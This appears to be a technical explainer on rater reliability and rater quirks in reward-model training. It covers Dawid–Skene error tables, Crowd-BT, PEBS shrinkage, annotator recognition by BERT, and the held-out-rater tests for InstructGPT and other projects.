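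Independence matters as much as the number of raters. If Joel and two colleagues all take length as a sign of effort, they will agree with one another more often than their accuracy alone would explain. The algorithm then overestimates their reliability and includes their shared bias in its estimate of the correct answers.

The method can also give one rater too much weight. Patient 2 received five 3s and two 4s, yet the 1979 fit put this patient in grade 4. The fit put three patients in grade 4, including patient 2, and five in grade 3. The second anaesthetist gave a 4 to all three and a 3 to all five, so the estimated probability that this anaesthetist gives a 4 to a grade-3 patient is zero. A single zero in the product rules out grade 3 for patient 2, whatever the other anaesthetists said. The reasoning is circular, because the estimate is zero only if patient 2 is already in grade 4.

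Pullin and colleagues prevent such zeros by adding roughly eight imaginary ratings to each row of each table, 60 percent of them correct. Their fit gives patient 2 a 0.98 probability of being grade 3 and disagrees with the 1979 grades on four patients in all. Reward models have a similar problem with zeros, because a lone vote drives the score difference between two responses to infinity.

### From grades to comparisons

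Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, brought rater reliability into the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each rater k one number, η_k, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. The probability that rater k picks A is then

P_k(A over B) = η_k × P(A over B) + (1 − η_k) × P(B over A),

where the probabilities on the right come from the ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. If A's score is 2 higher, the Bradley–Terry probability is 0.88, and a rater with η = 0.9 picks A with probability 0.80. A rater with η = 0.5 picks A half the time whatever the scores are, so that rater's choices have no influence on them. If η is close to 0, the model counts every choice as a vote for the opposite response.

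Scores can still become infinite when a rater is discounted, because a single vote from a rater with η = 0.9 fits better the further apart the scores are. Chen and colleagues therefore add an imaginary object to the data and give every real object one win and one loss against it, which keeps the scores finite.

They first tested the method on simulated data, with 100 objects whose true order they knew and 100 raters who were right two-thirds of the time on average. They used 4,000 judgments each time but varied how many raters judged each pair. Accuracy below is the share of object pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order.

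| Design | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Crowd-BT accuracy | Correlation of estimated and true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one judgment each | 0.849 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| 400 pairs, ten judgments each | 0.803 | 0.893 | 0.957 |
| 200 pairs, twenty judgments each | 0.745 | 0.793 | 0.972 |

Crowd-BT recovered the raters' reliability even when no two raters judged the same pair, because each object appeared in about 80 comparisons. The other comparisons show roughly where an object ranks, so a rater who keeps contradicting them stands out.

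When the simulated raters were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT found the reversed solution and put 11 percent of pairs in the right order. Initializing it with each rater's score on five pairs with known answers raised this to 90 percent.

In a test on real data, 624 people in the United States and Canada judged which of two passages was harder to read, with passages drawn from 491 documents. The documents already had reading levels from 1 to 12, which served as the right answers. From 12,728 comparisons, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8 percent of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting did worst, at 66.9 percent.

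The gain is small, partly because most of these raters were good. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect, which is hard to believe. Each rater contributed only about 20 judgments, so some of those estimates probably reached the limit of their range for lack of data, as the second anaesthetist's did.

### One label per pair

Unlike the objects in Chen's simulations, a response in chatbot preference data usually appears in only one pair or a few, often with a single judgment on each. Rater reliability can't be estimated from one label per item when nothing links the items. In an example from Swartz and colleagues, 60 percent of labels fall in one category. This could mean that 60 percent of the items belong there and the rater never errs, or that all of them do and the rater errs 40 percent of the time. Collecting more labels makes the 60 percent more precise but doesn't help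 to choose between these explanations.

A rater's reliability can then be estimated only through a model shared across pairs. The reward model can serve as this shared model because it uses other raters' choices on similar pairs to predict what most people would choose. A rater who often disagrees with its predictions gets a lower η.

This fails if the reward model has memorized its training data. Every recorded choice then agrees with the scores, and the best-fitting η is 1 for everyone, including a rater who clicked at random. A developer who wants to know which raters are unreliable needs to compare each rater's choices with the scores of a model that didn't train on those choices.

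Even a good estimate of Tom's reliability would reveal little about how he judges. Suppose one pair in twenty differs in an exclamation mark, and Tom disagrees with the other raters on half of those. His η would be about 0.975, and Crowd-BT would treat his disagreements as rare random errors that could occur on any pair. Because the order of responses in a pair is arbitrary, an error table can show that a rater picks the first response too often or calls too many ties, but not that his choices depend on exclamation marks.

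With several raters per pair, developers can apply Dawid and Skene's method directly. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) fit an error table for each rater with three possible answers: one response, the other, or a tie. They train a policy on the inferred winners, drop the inferred ties, and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With their scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. No setting of the coefficient lowers a weight below 0.5, so divided pairs still influence the policy considerably.

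Inferring the answers and the error rates together only partly protects raters who happened to judge ambiguous pairs, though Huang and colleagues argue that it keeps their reliability scores from penalizing such raters. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on easy and hard items, so a specialist who receives only hard prompts can look careless. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add a measure of difficulty for each item to deal with this.

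Dawid and Skene's method also sorts quality into a few classes. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges' verdicts, shows that if quality varies continuously, this sorting causes an error that more data doesn't remove.

### Whether there is an answer to be wrong about

There is a correct answer to whether a tooth has decay, but there may be none to whether a long response about boiling eggs is better than a short one. These models still count every departure from the inferred truth as error. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", though they describe it as a statistical summary of conflicting views that needn't be objectively correct. The arithmetic is the same whether the preference is called a truth or a summary.

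In a hypothetical data set, responses differ only in length. Seventy percent of raters, including Joel, always choose the longer response, and the other thirty percent, including Farah, always choose the shorter. Crowd-BT can fit these data perfectly by treating the longer response as the better one, with η = 1 for Joel and η = 0 for Farah. It then counts Farah's vote for a short answer as evidence for the long one. In a more varied data set, her η would be higher and the model would discount her votes rather than reverse them, including her votes on pairs where length doesn't matter.

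Researchers who study disagreement between annotators object to the assumption that each example has one correct label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that this is a myth, and that disagreement carries information about ambiguous examples as well as careless people. Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" in 2022 for disagreement in which more than one label is plausible, and urged researchers to stop treating it simply as noise to remove. The disagreements over length and vague prompts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 support this view.

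Raters can still be wrong, but much depends on what the developer asks them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two early projects that both treated raters' judgments as evidence. DeepMind asked raters whether a response broke a particular rule, such as one against offering financial advice, and a rater can be mistaken about that. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, hoping that the variety of their judgments would make up for less checking. An error table makes sense for DeepMind's question, but it is much less clear what would count as a mistake in answering Anthropic's.

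Another approach measures a rater's reliability without comparing them to other raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring each person on consistency over time, across different wordings and across different orders of presentation, then giving consistent people more weight in training. Farah would keep her full weight under this scheme, whereas Dawid and Skene's method would reduce it. Tom would also keep his full weight, because his quirk is perfectly consistent.

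When a question has a correct answer, a rater's consistency is poor evidence that the rater is right. The first anaesthetist gave patient 12 a 2 on all three occasions, while the other four gave this patient 3, 3, 4 and 3. The repeated 2s show that the first anaesthetist meant to give that rating, but not who was right.

### Shrinking a rater towards the average

Some differences between raters come from how they use a scale. One person gives a decent response 60 out of 100 and another gives it 85, though both would rank it the same way among other responses. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates and corrects for these differences after the reward model has been trained on pooled choices. For each rater j, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) fits a line:

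rating = α_j × reward-model score + β_j + noise.

The offset β_j reflects how generous the rater is overall, and the slope α_j reflects how strongly the ratings respond to the model's score. A line fitted to a handful of ratings mostly follows their noise, however. Shrinkage deals with this by moving each rater's estimate part of the way towards the average over all raters:

estimate = ω × (the rater's own fit) + (1 − ω) × (the average), where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

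Here τ² is how much raters truly vary, and V is how uncertain the rater's own fit is. With many ratings, V is small and ω approaches 1, so PEBS relies on the rater's own data. With few ratings, it relies mostly on the average.

Raj estimates that raters' offsets in the PRISM ratings have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and that single ratings scatter around the fitted values by about 23.5 points. If someone's first six ratings average 20 points higher than the model predicts for a typical rater, the weight ω is 0.56, and PEBS adds about 11 points to its predictions for that person. If the gap were still 20 points after 60 ratings, ω would be 0.93 and the correction about 18.5 points.

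Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting ratings left out of the line fitting. A single line for everyone had a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points, and a separate line for each rater, without shrinkage, had an error of 23.73. Shrinkage lowered the error to 23.33, 8.58 percent below the single line. The reduction was 5.88 percent when the test left out whole conversations, and that test is a better guide to how PEBS would do on a rater's next conversation.

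Most of the improvement comes from the offset. Shrinking only the offsets cuts the error by 7.46 percent, and a similar gain appears even if Raj shuffles the reward model's scores, so it requires no information about the responses. It mainly reflects that some people give high ratings. This habit is stable, since fitting on a rater's earlier ratings and predicting the later ones still cuts the error by 7.55 percent. Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explain almost none of it. Generosity with ratings is therefore a rater quirk in the strict sense, and a pooled model averages it away.

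As long as the slope is positive, PEBS can't change which response a rater is predicted to prefer, because a rising line keeps the scores in the same order. Accuracy on PRISM pairs was 68.34 percent with either the single line or PEBS. The offset, which accounts for most of the gain in predicting ratings, also cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Raj reports a 5.7 percent lower Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs and credits it mainly to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the offsets cancelling.

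PEBS reduced the error on MultiPref by 0.47 percent, whereas Raj's formula had predicted a reduction of 17.96 percent. Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that differences are normally distributed, which doesn't suit MultiPref's five-step scale. To capture a quirk like Tom's, a model would need to be able to rank responses differently for a particular rater, for instance by learning a separate representation of each person.

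## Three language datasets in which models recognized the annotator

A model can identify a rater without being given a name if the text reveals who the rater is. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested for this in three datasets that predate chat assistants. They used BERT-base, a small language model that Google released in 2018.

The people called annotators in these datasets wrote the examples themselves. For MNLI, an annotator read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, annotators turned a scientific fact into a multiple-choice question and made up the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions linking two everyday concepts.

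| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Average per annotator | Share from the five most productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 1,059 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 65 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 84 | 70% |

One annotator wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA, or about 1,300 questions. If that annotator has a habit that correlates with the right answer, a model can score well by learning the habit.

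### Giving the model a name, then asking for one

Geva and colleagues first added the annotator's ID to the start of every example and compared BERT's accuracy with and without it. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 on MNLI. The gains on OpenBookQA (p = 0.018) and MNLI (p < 0.000001) were statistically significant, but the gain on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.12) was not.

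An annotator's ID can help a model because how well a word predicts the label can depend on who wrote the sentence. Suppose one MNLI annotator writes most contradictions by adding the word "never", while another uses "never" in all kinds of sentences. The word is then a strong clue to the label only for a model that can identify the writer.

Next, the researchers trained BERT to identify the author of an example from the text alone. The possible labels were the dataset's five most productive annotators and "other". The researchers calculated an F1 score for each annotator, which is high only if the model identifies most of that person's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to them. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.80 for the most productive OpenBookQA annotator. On MNLI, every score was below 0.5.

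Guessing earns a higher F1 for annotators who wrote more of the data. A model that attributed every example to one annotator would score 2s / (1 + s) for that person, where s is the person's share of the data. This is 0.39 for the OpenBookQA annotator with 24 percent, so a score of 0.80 reflects real recognition. For an MNLI annotator with 2.4 percent it is only 0.05, so a score well below 0.5 could still be much better than guessing.

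### Unfamiliar writers

The third experiment tested BERT on annotators whose examples were not in its training data. Geva and colleagues used all of one productive annotator's examples as the test set, and did the same with groups of five less productive annotators. The table shows how accuracy on these test sets differed, in percentage points, from accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

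| Dataset | One productive annotator | Five less productive annotators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The 23-point drop comes from a test set of only about 44 questions, so each question is worth more than two points. But accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five OpenBookQA groups, which would be surprising if it were due to chance. The CommonsenseQA groups were just as small, and their results varied by 7 to 11 points between training runs, too much to support a conclusion either way.

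A drop could also mean that the new annotators write harder questions. To check this, the researchers moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of each productive annotator's test examples into the training set, and removed the same number of other training examples to keep its size constant. Seeing a few of an annotator's examples should help a model much more with the rest if the trouble is an unfamiliar style than if the questions are simply hard.

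Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For the fifth most productive OpenBookQA annotator, the largest transfer was only about 110 questions. Accuracy also rose for annotators whose questions were easy to begin with. BERT scored 7.7 points higher than usual on one CommonsenseQA annotator's questions before training on any of them, and it still improved after training on some.

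This is good evidence that BERT was learning something particular to each person, though not necessarily a writing style. An annotator who returns to the same subjects could produce the same result, because training on one question about magnets may help the model with the next. Geva and colleagues also ran the control only on the productive annotators, not on the groups with the largest drops, so some of the 23 points may still be due to difficulty.

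On MNLI, moving examples made almost no difference. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because MNLI is larger and its work was spread more evenly among annotators. Without its most productive annotator, MNLI still has about 364,000 examples by 379 people, so BERT's training data probably still includes most ways of writing a contradiction. OpenBookQA, by comparison, has about 4,100 questions without its most productive annotator.

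The average MNLI annotator wrote 16 times as many examples as the average OpenBookQA annotator, so a large amount of data from one person isn't enough to cause the problem. Each person's share of the dataset probably matters more, but three datasets can't settle this, since MNLI is also a different task. Annotator IDs helped on MNLI, so its annotators did have habits that BERT could use, but BERT had trouble identifying the annotator from the text.

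Geva and colleagues recommend that no annotator contribute to both the training set and the test set. Otherwise a model can score higher on the test set by recognizing the annotators.

### What raters leave behind

A rater who chooses between two responses reveals much less about their identity than someone who writes a question. If the developer supplies the prompts and language models write the responses, the rater contributes only the choice, and a reward model can't use that choice as a clue because the choice is what it has to predict. Any hint of who is judging must come from how the developer assigned the prompts, for example if one rater gets half the cooking questions.

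Geva's findings apply more directly when raters write their own prompts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected data this way. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked and picked one of two responses at each turn. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, all with the same person's messages in the prompt.

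Roughly 20 people also produced about 80 percent of the data. If that share held for the 86,000 comparisons in the first part of the collection, they averaged about 3,400 choices each, compared with 225 for the average MultiPref rater. Anthropic judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't filter them by agreement with others. It also discouraged repetition, which Bai and colleagues think may have led experienced workers to choose more esoteric subjects. That could make a prolific rater's prompts easier to recognize, because few others would write about the same things.

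One of Anthropic's checks for overfitting could miss a quirk learned this way. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores. But if the same 20 people supplied most of both halves, both models could learn the same quirk and score it similarly.

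### From a prompt to a preference

To learn Tom's quirk, a reward model has to both recognize his prompts and change how much an exclamation mark counts against a response to them. Recognition alone isn't enough because the predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

Suppose that Tom is again one of 40 raters who do equal amounts of work, and that the others don't care about exclamation marks. He writes "pls" in 60 percent of his prompts, compared with 1 percent for the others, so about 61 percent of the prompts containing "pls" are his. When the two responses to one of these prompts differ only in an exclamation mark, the one without it wins 80 percent of the time, and the best-fitting score difference is 1.4. Without "pls" as a clue, it would be 0.05. The model would also apply Tom's preference to any new user who writes "pls".

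Classifiers can identify the writers of real prompts quite well. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 users of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The median message was 98 characters long. After training on 16 messages per person, the best classifier identified the writer of a new message 64.2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. A method that only counted words and two-word phrases reached 63.0 percent. Among 100 users, which is closer to the size of many rater pools, a version of the word-counting method reached 76.9 percent.

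When another model paraphrased the messages, accuracy fell to 42.9 percent, which is still hundreds of times better than guessing. Patel and colleagues conclude from the drop that the clue lies entirely in surface wording, but what people ask about probably helps to identify them too. A reward model could use either clue. The figures are for internet addresses in WildChat, and several people may share an address.

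The method was much worse at deciding whether a message came from any known user. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, word counting rejected 38 percent of messages from known users and accepted 38 percent of messages from strangers. Almost everyone who talks to a finished assistant is absent from its reward model's training data. If the reward model had linked a preference to Tom's way of writing, it might therefore apply that preference to many people who write only a little like him.

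Classifiers can also identify annotators from their labels when the labels come with explanations. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. With an adjustment to reduce the influence of the question's content, the best classifier was right 56.5 percent of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25 percent by guessing. Accuracy reached 96.4 percent when the researchers averaged 50 annotations from the same person. A reward model scores one conversation at a time, so the single-annotation result is the better guide to how well it could recognize a rater, though a long conversation gives it more of the rater's writing.

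BERT is also a weak guide to what current models can recognize. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) built an agent that identified pseudonymous Hacker News users with high precision from their profiles and conversations. The agent had internet access and its task was to identify people, whereas training rewards a reward model for recognizing a rater only if this helps it predict choices.

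Some evidence suggests that reward models respond to cues about the user. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt described the person as white or male. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), three reward models scored the same responses to 127 questions under different user profiles. The profile explained between 7 and 30 percent of the variation in scores, but its effect differed between models. When the profile described a distressed and vulnerable user, one model gave its highest scores and another gave its lowest.

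Much of this effect could cancel out when a model compares two responses to the same user. But the reward model in the first experiment also favored content tailored to the user in the prompt, and that effect might not cancel out. Neither experiment traced the scores to particular raters, and a model could have learned to associate kinds of people with kinds of answers before it saw any preference data.

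### No one has yet named raters from preference pairs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Geva's recognition test on preference data by training a model to name individual raters from the pairs they judged. PRISM would allow this test because it records who wrote each prompt and rated the responses. A researcher could train one classifier on the prompts alone and another on the prompts, responses and choices. Any improvement in the second would show how much the choices help identify raters beyond what is possible from their writing. In the closest result so far, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models had memorized a trait of a group, the people from one recruitment wave.

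*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual tastes in the choices themselves. Its model uses the identity of whoever made each choice and combines a shared scoring rule with an adjustment for each person. If people have distinctive tastes, a person's own adjustment should predict that person's new choices better than someone else's does. In PRISM and in Community Alignment, another dataset in which people judge responses to their own prompts, it did no better. Removing the adjustments changed accuracy on new Community Alignment pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points.

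The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with conflicting preferences, and each user's own adjustment beat another user's by about 40 percentage points. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54 to 83 percent. But the method matched only about half of the artificial users to their own preferences, so it is much better at detecting that people differ than at identifying whose preferences are whose.

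These results make it less likely that a reward model would gain much by recognizing ordinary raters from their prompts. They are weak evidence about rare quirks, and Eldagla and colleagues warn that their method could miss weaker preferences. They used 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs each, and trained on about 60 percent of the pairs. If one in twenty of Tom's pairs differs in an exclamation mark, he would supply about seven useful training examples. Learning his quirk perfectly would raise accuracy on his own pairs by about 2.5 percentage points, but average accuracy across the 200 users by only about 0.01 points.

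## InstructGPT: testing a reward model on raters it never saw

Researchers can look for quirks without identifying individual raters by testing a reward model on raters who were held out of its training data. The model should predict new raters' choices almost as well as those of the raters it trained on if it has learned what raters have in common, but if it relies on particular raters' habits, it should do worse on new ones, as BERT did on unfamiliar OpenBookQA annotators. OpenAI ran this kind of test in 2022 with InstructGPT's contractors.

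### Five groups of contractors

Ouyang and colleagues divided their roughly 40 contractors into five groups. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. They ran the training with three random seeds. The models correctly predicted 69.6 ± 0.9 percent of held-out raters' choices and 72.4 ± 0.4 percent of the choices of raters in their training data.

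Because of the rotation, every contractor counts towards both averages, so the 2.8-point gap can't come from a test group that happened to be hard to predict. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. The paper's error bars are 95 percent confidence intervals, so if the two margins are independent, the gap is more than five times its standard error.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the 72.4 percent was measured on comparisons the models had trained on or on new comparisons by the same people. OpenAI had set aside about 18,000 prompts for validation, so new comparisons were available, but the paper doesn't confirm that the researchers used them.

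If the models had already trained on those comparisons, the 2.8-point gap includes the effect of any memorization, and that effect was small. A model that correctly predicts 69.6 percent of unfamiliar choices would reach 72.4 percent by memorizing about 9 percent of the choices in its training data and predicting the rest as accurately as unfamiliar ones. It would have predicted most of the memorized choices correctly anyway.

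If the comparisons were new, stored votes couldn't have helped the models, so the test can't show how many individual votes they had stored. The gap would instead reflect things that carry over from one of a rater's choices to the next, which could include subject matter as well as quirks. Contractors wrote roughly a fifth of the reward model's training prompts, and a contractor who also ranked responses to those prompts would have helped train the model on that contractor's favourite subjects.

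### The best possible score without knowing anyone

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of comparisons, almost exactly the models' accuracy on familiar raters. The models might still have been able to reach higher accuracy without knowing the individual raters. A model that knows only the consensus preference can usually predict a rater's choice better than another rater's choice does, because the other rater sometimes sides with the minority.

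Suppose that raters are independent draws from one pool, and that a share p of the pool prefers the more popular response in a given pair. Write m = 2p − 1 for the margin by which that response wins, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Then:

chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + m²) / 2

chance that the consensus matches one rater = p = (1 + m) / 2

An average agreement of 0.726 means that m² averages 0.452 over all pairs. The average of m itself depends on how the disagreement is spread, but it has limits in both directions:

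- Since m lies between 0 and 1, squaring it never makes it larger. The average of m is therefore at least 0.452, and a perfect predictor of the consensus matches a rater at least 72.6 percent of the time.
- The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The average of m is therefore at most √0.452, or 0.672, and the predictor matches a rater at most 83.6 percent of the time.

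The lower limit applies if raters are unanimous on 45.2 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest. The upper limit applies if they split 83.6 to 16.4 on every pair. Real data presumably lie in between.

A model could therefore reach 72.4 percent accuracy without knowing anything about individual raters, since always picking the more popular response would be right at least 72.6 percent of the time. The models may still have learned some raters' habits. They hadn't learned the consensus perfectly, because they predicted only 69.6 percent of held-out raters' choices correctly. If every pair split raters 83.6 to 16.4, that accuracy would mean the models picked the popular response on 79 percent of pairs. A model could make up for some of those misses by knowing the habits of the raters it was trained on.

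The limits are approximate because the paper doesn't explain how the agreement rate counts ties. OpenAI's interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped tied pairs from the training data.

### Nine responses, 36 linked comparisons

OpenAI did find overfitting in these reward models, but it came from the way contractors ranked responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. In a ranking of nine, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking contains no more information than about 18.5 independent yes-or-no answers.

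When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the eight pairs containing a given response were spread across the training run, and each could change the model's parameters separately. Earlier updates had already raised the score of the winning response or lowered the score of the losing one by the time the model reached a later pair. The model could then predict the result by memorizing the two texts, without learning what makes a response good in general. A single pass through the data therefore had much the same effect as several passes.

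The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and the training program averages the losses from all 36 pairs before updating the parameters. Learning from one pair therefore can't affect the prediction for another pair in the same ranking in the same step. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy and loss on validation data. The method also takes less compute, since it needs nine passes through the model per ranking instead of 36. Averaging gives every ranking the same weight however many pairs it contains.

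Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs, so the whole training run took only about 520 updates. A second pass through the data still made the model overfit quickly, whereas changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference.

This kind of overfitting is to particular texts, but it could still preserve one person's judgment, because a single contractor usually produced the whole ranking. If Tom ranks a good response last because of its exclamation mark, or Ines drags one there by mistake, that response loses all eight of its comparisons. With shuffled pairs, the model would train on that one decision eight separate times.

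Batching by prompt removes that repetition. It does much less to keep the model from learning a quirk that recurs on many prompts, because those rankings end up in different updates. If the same contractors judged the validation data, better validation accuracy would not rule out that the model had learned such a quirk.

### Raters who were alike to begin with

The five-group test only measures how well the models generalize to people who resemble the training raters, and OpenAI's contractors had a lot in common. They came through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies labeled data. All had done well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings agreed with the researchers', with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. They followed the same written instructions, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room.

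Like Nvidia's filtering of HelpSteer2, such screening can exclude both Tom and Farah, so the test's reassuring result may be partly due to whom OpenAI hired. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35 and just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian. The reward model might have predicted the preferences of a group recruited elsewhere less accurately.

OpenAI also hired a separate set of raters who produced no training data and took no screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the training contractors did. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers". The result supports that modest claim but is a weak test for quirks, because the largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85 percent of direct comparisons. When one response follows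 the instruction and the other ignores it, a rater's taste in punctuation rarely changes the choice. A more sensitive test would compare two chat models of similar quality that differ in the suspected habit.

These new raters came from the same vendors as the screened contractors and agreed with one another more often, on 77.3 percent of comparisons. So there's little sign that they were a more varied group.

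An average can also hide raters whose choices the model predicts poorly. If the model did no better than guessing for one held-out rater in ten and predicted 71.8 percent of the others' choices, its overall accuracy would still be 69.6 percent. The paper gives no results for individual raters, so the published figures can't rule this out.

A learned quirk could be just as hard to spot. A model might gain 2.5 points on Tom's choices by learning his quirk, but averaged over the roughly 32 raters in a training set, that gain is less than 0.1 points, well within the margin of 0.4.

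### A summarizer that learned to copy

Testing a reward model on held-out raters can't detect a bias they share with the training raters. An earlier OpenAI project shows how much such a bias can affect a model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an ancestor of InstructGPT, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each task, raters from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times.

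The resulting model mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. On both tasks, they preferred a trivial method that copied the first three sentences of the source to the trained model.

The researchers disagreed with the raters and thought the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes the raters' choices to a shortcut. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Raters wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies its source is much faster than checking whether it is accurate.

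The shortcut did produce more accurate summaries. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each task, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The raters were rewarding accuracy, which the researchers wanted, but neglecting how well a summary covered the main points.

Ziegler and colleagues didn't test their reward model on held-out raters, but it would probably have passed. New raters from the same company, with the same instructions and the same reason to hurry, would also have favoured copies, so a model that had learned to reward copying would have predicted their choices well. The researchers call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. They discovered the problem by reading and judging the summaries themselves.

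InstructGPT has a milder problem of this kind. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging comes partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward answers that acknowledge uncertainty. Every contractor had those instructions, so holding out a fifth of the contractors wouldn't reveal the effect.

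### Later tests with held-out raters

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer version of the test in *LoRe*, while developing a method for personalizing reward models. They took a published reward model, kept its internal features fixed, and trained a new final layer on the pooled choices of half the raters. They then tested the model on both halves of the raters using only new pairs, which avoids the ambiguity in InstructGPT's 72.4 percent.

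Bose and colleagues used two data sets. The first comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, the follow-up to the copying summarizer. It records which worker made each choice, and Bose and colleagues used data from the 40 workers who had made at least 50 judgments. The second is PRISM, from which they used data from 1,286 participants. The table shows accuracy in percent.

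| Data | Familiar raters, original model | Familiar raters, new layer | Held-out raters, original model | Held-out raters, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 100 pairs per rater | 56.3 | 60.0 | 57.3 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, 150 pairs per rater | 56.3 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 64.3 |
| PRISM | 58.8 | 64.0 | 57.3 | 61.0 |

Most of what the new layer learned also helped it predict the choices of raters it hadn't trained on. With 150 pairs per rater, accuracy on the summaries rose by about 7 points for both the raters it had trained on and the new ones. On PRISM, the new layer was 3 points more accurate for the raters it had trained on than for the new ones. But the original model, which had trained on neither group, already showed a 1.5-point difference in the same direction, so only the other half of the gap could come from training on those raters' choices.

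The new layer has 4,096 weights and trained on at most about 3,000 pairs, so it could fit nearly every vote. A more serious limitation is that its features are fixed, so it can't learn to recognize Tom's prompts unless the original model already represents whatever makes them distinctive. Fine-tuning the whole model might produce a larger gap.

The test can detect dependence on individual raters when a model has an easy way to learn it. In the same experiment, PAL, a method that gives each rater a separate set of weights, predicted 70.8 percent of choices by the PRISM raters it was trained on. It predicted only 59.0 percent for held-out raters, even after learning from a few of their choices.

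Two tests from 2026 lack a proper comparison with familiar raters. In one, Raj fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the choices of 1,113 PRISM participants, and it correctly predicted 64.0 percent of the choices of 278 others. It scored 68.34 percent on pairs from nearly all participants, but those pairs almost certainly overlap with its training data. The gap could therefore come from unfamiliar raters, unfamiliar pairs, or both.

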